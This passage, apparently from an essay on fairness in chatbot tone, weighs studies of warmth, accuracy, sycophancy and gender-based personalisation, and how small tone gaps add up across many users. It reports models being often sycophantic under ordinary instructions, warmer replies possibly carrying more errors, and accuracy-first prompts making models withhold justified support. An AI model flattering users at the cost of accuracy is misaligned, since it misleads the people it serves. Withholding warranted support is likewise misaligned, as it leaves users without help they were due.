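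Users who get a friendlier tone may therefore also get worse information. If a chatbot is warmer to women, it may also be less likely to correct them. But these studies compare differently trained models, and it isn't clear that a single model makes more mistakes in its warmer replies. An auditor can find out by checking the replies for errors as well as scoring their tone.

Users may not notice when warmer replies contain more errors. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who talked to a chatbot with an "objective" persona rated their trust in it 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people trusted an extroverted financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. A group that gets warmer but less accurate replies could therefore be more satisfied than other groups, and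 a survey of users would not reveal the harm.

### Adapting tone to the user

Many users probably want the chatbot to adapt its tone to them, though the argument for harm also assumes they don't. A frightened patient and a medical student can ask the same question about a tumour, and the same tone won't suit both.

*FIGS* (2026) shows that giving current models the same instruction for every user can protect some users from flattery but leave others without reassurance they deserve. It tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on conversations in which the user wanted agreement and sometimes deserved it. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Telling them to put accuracy first made every model less sycophantic, but most of them also more often failed to give support that the user's situation justified.

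The case against adaptation is strongest when the chatbot uses a person's group to guess what they want. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men prefer a friendly tone to a direct one. A chatbot that is friendly to all women and direct to all men will get the tone wrong for 40% of its users, compared with 50% if it is friendly to everyone. Guessing by gender reduces errors on average, but every woman who prefers directness gets the wrong tone because of what other women like. If the chatbot asked each user, it could avoid most of these errors without using gender.

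Derner and colleagues' study shows how easily weak evidence can lead to this kind of guessing. In their abstract, they report that the friendly style improved success "among female participants only" and recommend personalising a chatbot's style. But the difference between its effects on women and men was not significant (p = 0.14). Men also did somewhat better with the friendly version, although that result could be due to chance. A developer who responded by making a chatbot friendly to women and direct to men would create the gap that audits look for, and might make the chatbot worse for men.

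The benefits of personalisation may also be smaller than they seem. For *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for five days. Some used a chatbot with a record of their earlier sessions, some used one with their answers to a long survey, and the rest used one with no information about them. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it came more from repeated use than from personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice. These chatbots used information that people had knowingly provided, so the study doesn't show what happens when a chatbot infers things about its users.

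A chatbot can adapt its tone to the request instead of the person. Shi and colleagues' training examples used a direct tone for maths, a firm one for resisting unwarranted agreement, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support. If women asked for emotional support more often than men, a chatbot trained this way would be warmer to women on average. If a man who sent the same message got the same tone, it would be hard to call this unfair, and a paired audit would correctly find no gap.

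This doesn't settle every case, because the way a message is written also gives hints about who the user is. A user who writes in simple English may want a simple answer, or may be an engineer writing in a third language. The chatbot could give the full answer in plain words and offer more technical detail. Imitating the user's English is riskier, as the Singaporean rater's reaction to exaggerated Singlish suggests.

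### Small differences and many users

Cold replies that happen only by chance will be spread fairly evenly across chatbot users over time, but a tone gap between groups keeps affecting the same people. With the 4.2-point difference in the earlier example, a woman who sent 1,000 requests would get a friendly reply about 42 more times than a man who sent the same requests.

People who worry about small gaps argue that they add up across many users. If a slightly less friendly tone lowers someone's chance of finishing a task by 0.6 percentage points, about 6,000 more people in a million will fail. They are worse off, even though none of them could trace the failure to the chatbot's tone. The average effect is tiny because the tone changes the outcome only for a few people who were close to giving up, while most would have succeeded or failed anyway.

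The opposing claim is that a difference nobody can perceive harms nobody, however many people receive it. This is convincing for insult, because a user can't feel slighted by a reply that seems perfectly friendly to her. It is less convincing for effects on decisions, because a phrase can influence someone who doesn't notice it.

No experiment described here shows whether such small differences in tone influence decisions. The 0.6-point estimate assumes that 4.2% of a change in style has 4.2% of the full change's effect. The true effect could be zero if people respond only to differences in tone that they notice. Testing the estimate directly would take about 100,000 people per group, compared with about 156 in Derner and colleagues' study. Only a company with a very popular chatbot could easily run a test of that size.

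The extra friendliness might help women finish tasks, but it might also come with more errors. Until someone measures both, multiplying the gap by the number of users gives a large total that could be a benefit or a harm.

Adding up small differences across many users is much more straightforward for content than for tone. If a chatbot is one percentage point more likely to tell eligible women than eligible men that they don't qualify for a benefit, 10,000 more women get a wrong answer for every million eligible women who ask than if it treated them like men. Some will check elsewhere and apply anyway, but all 10,000 have received false information, even if the reply was friendly.
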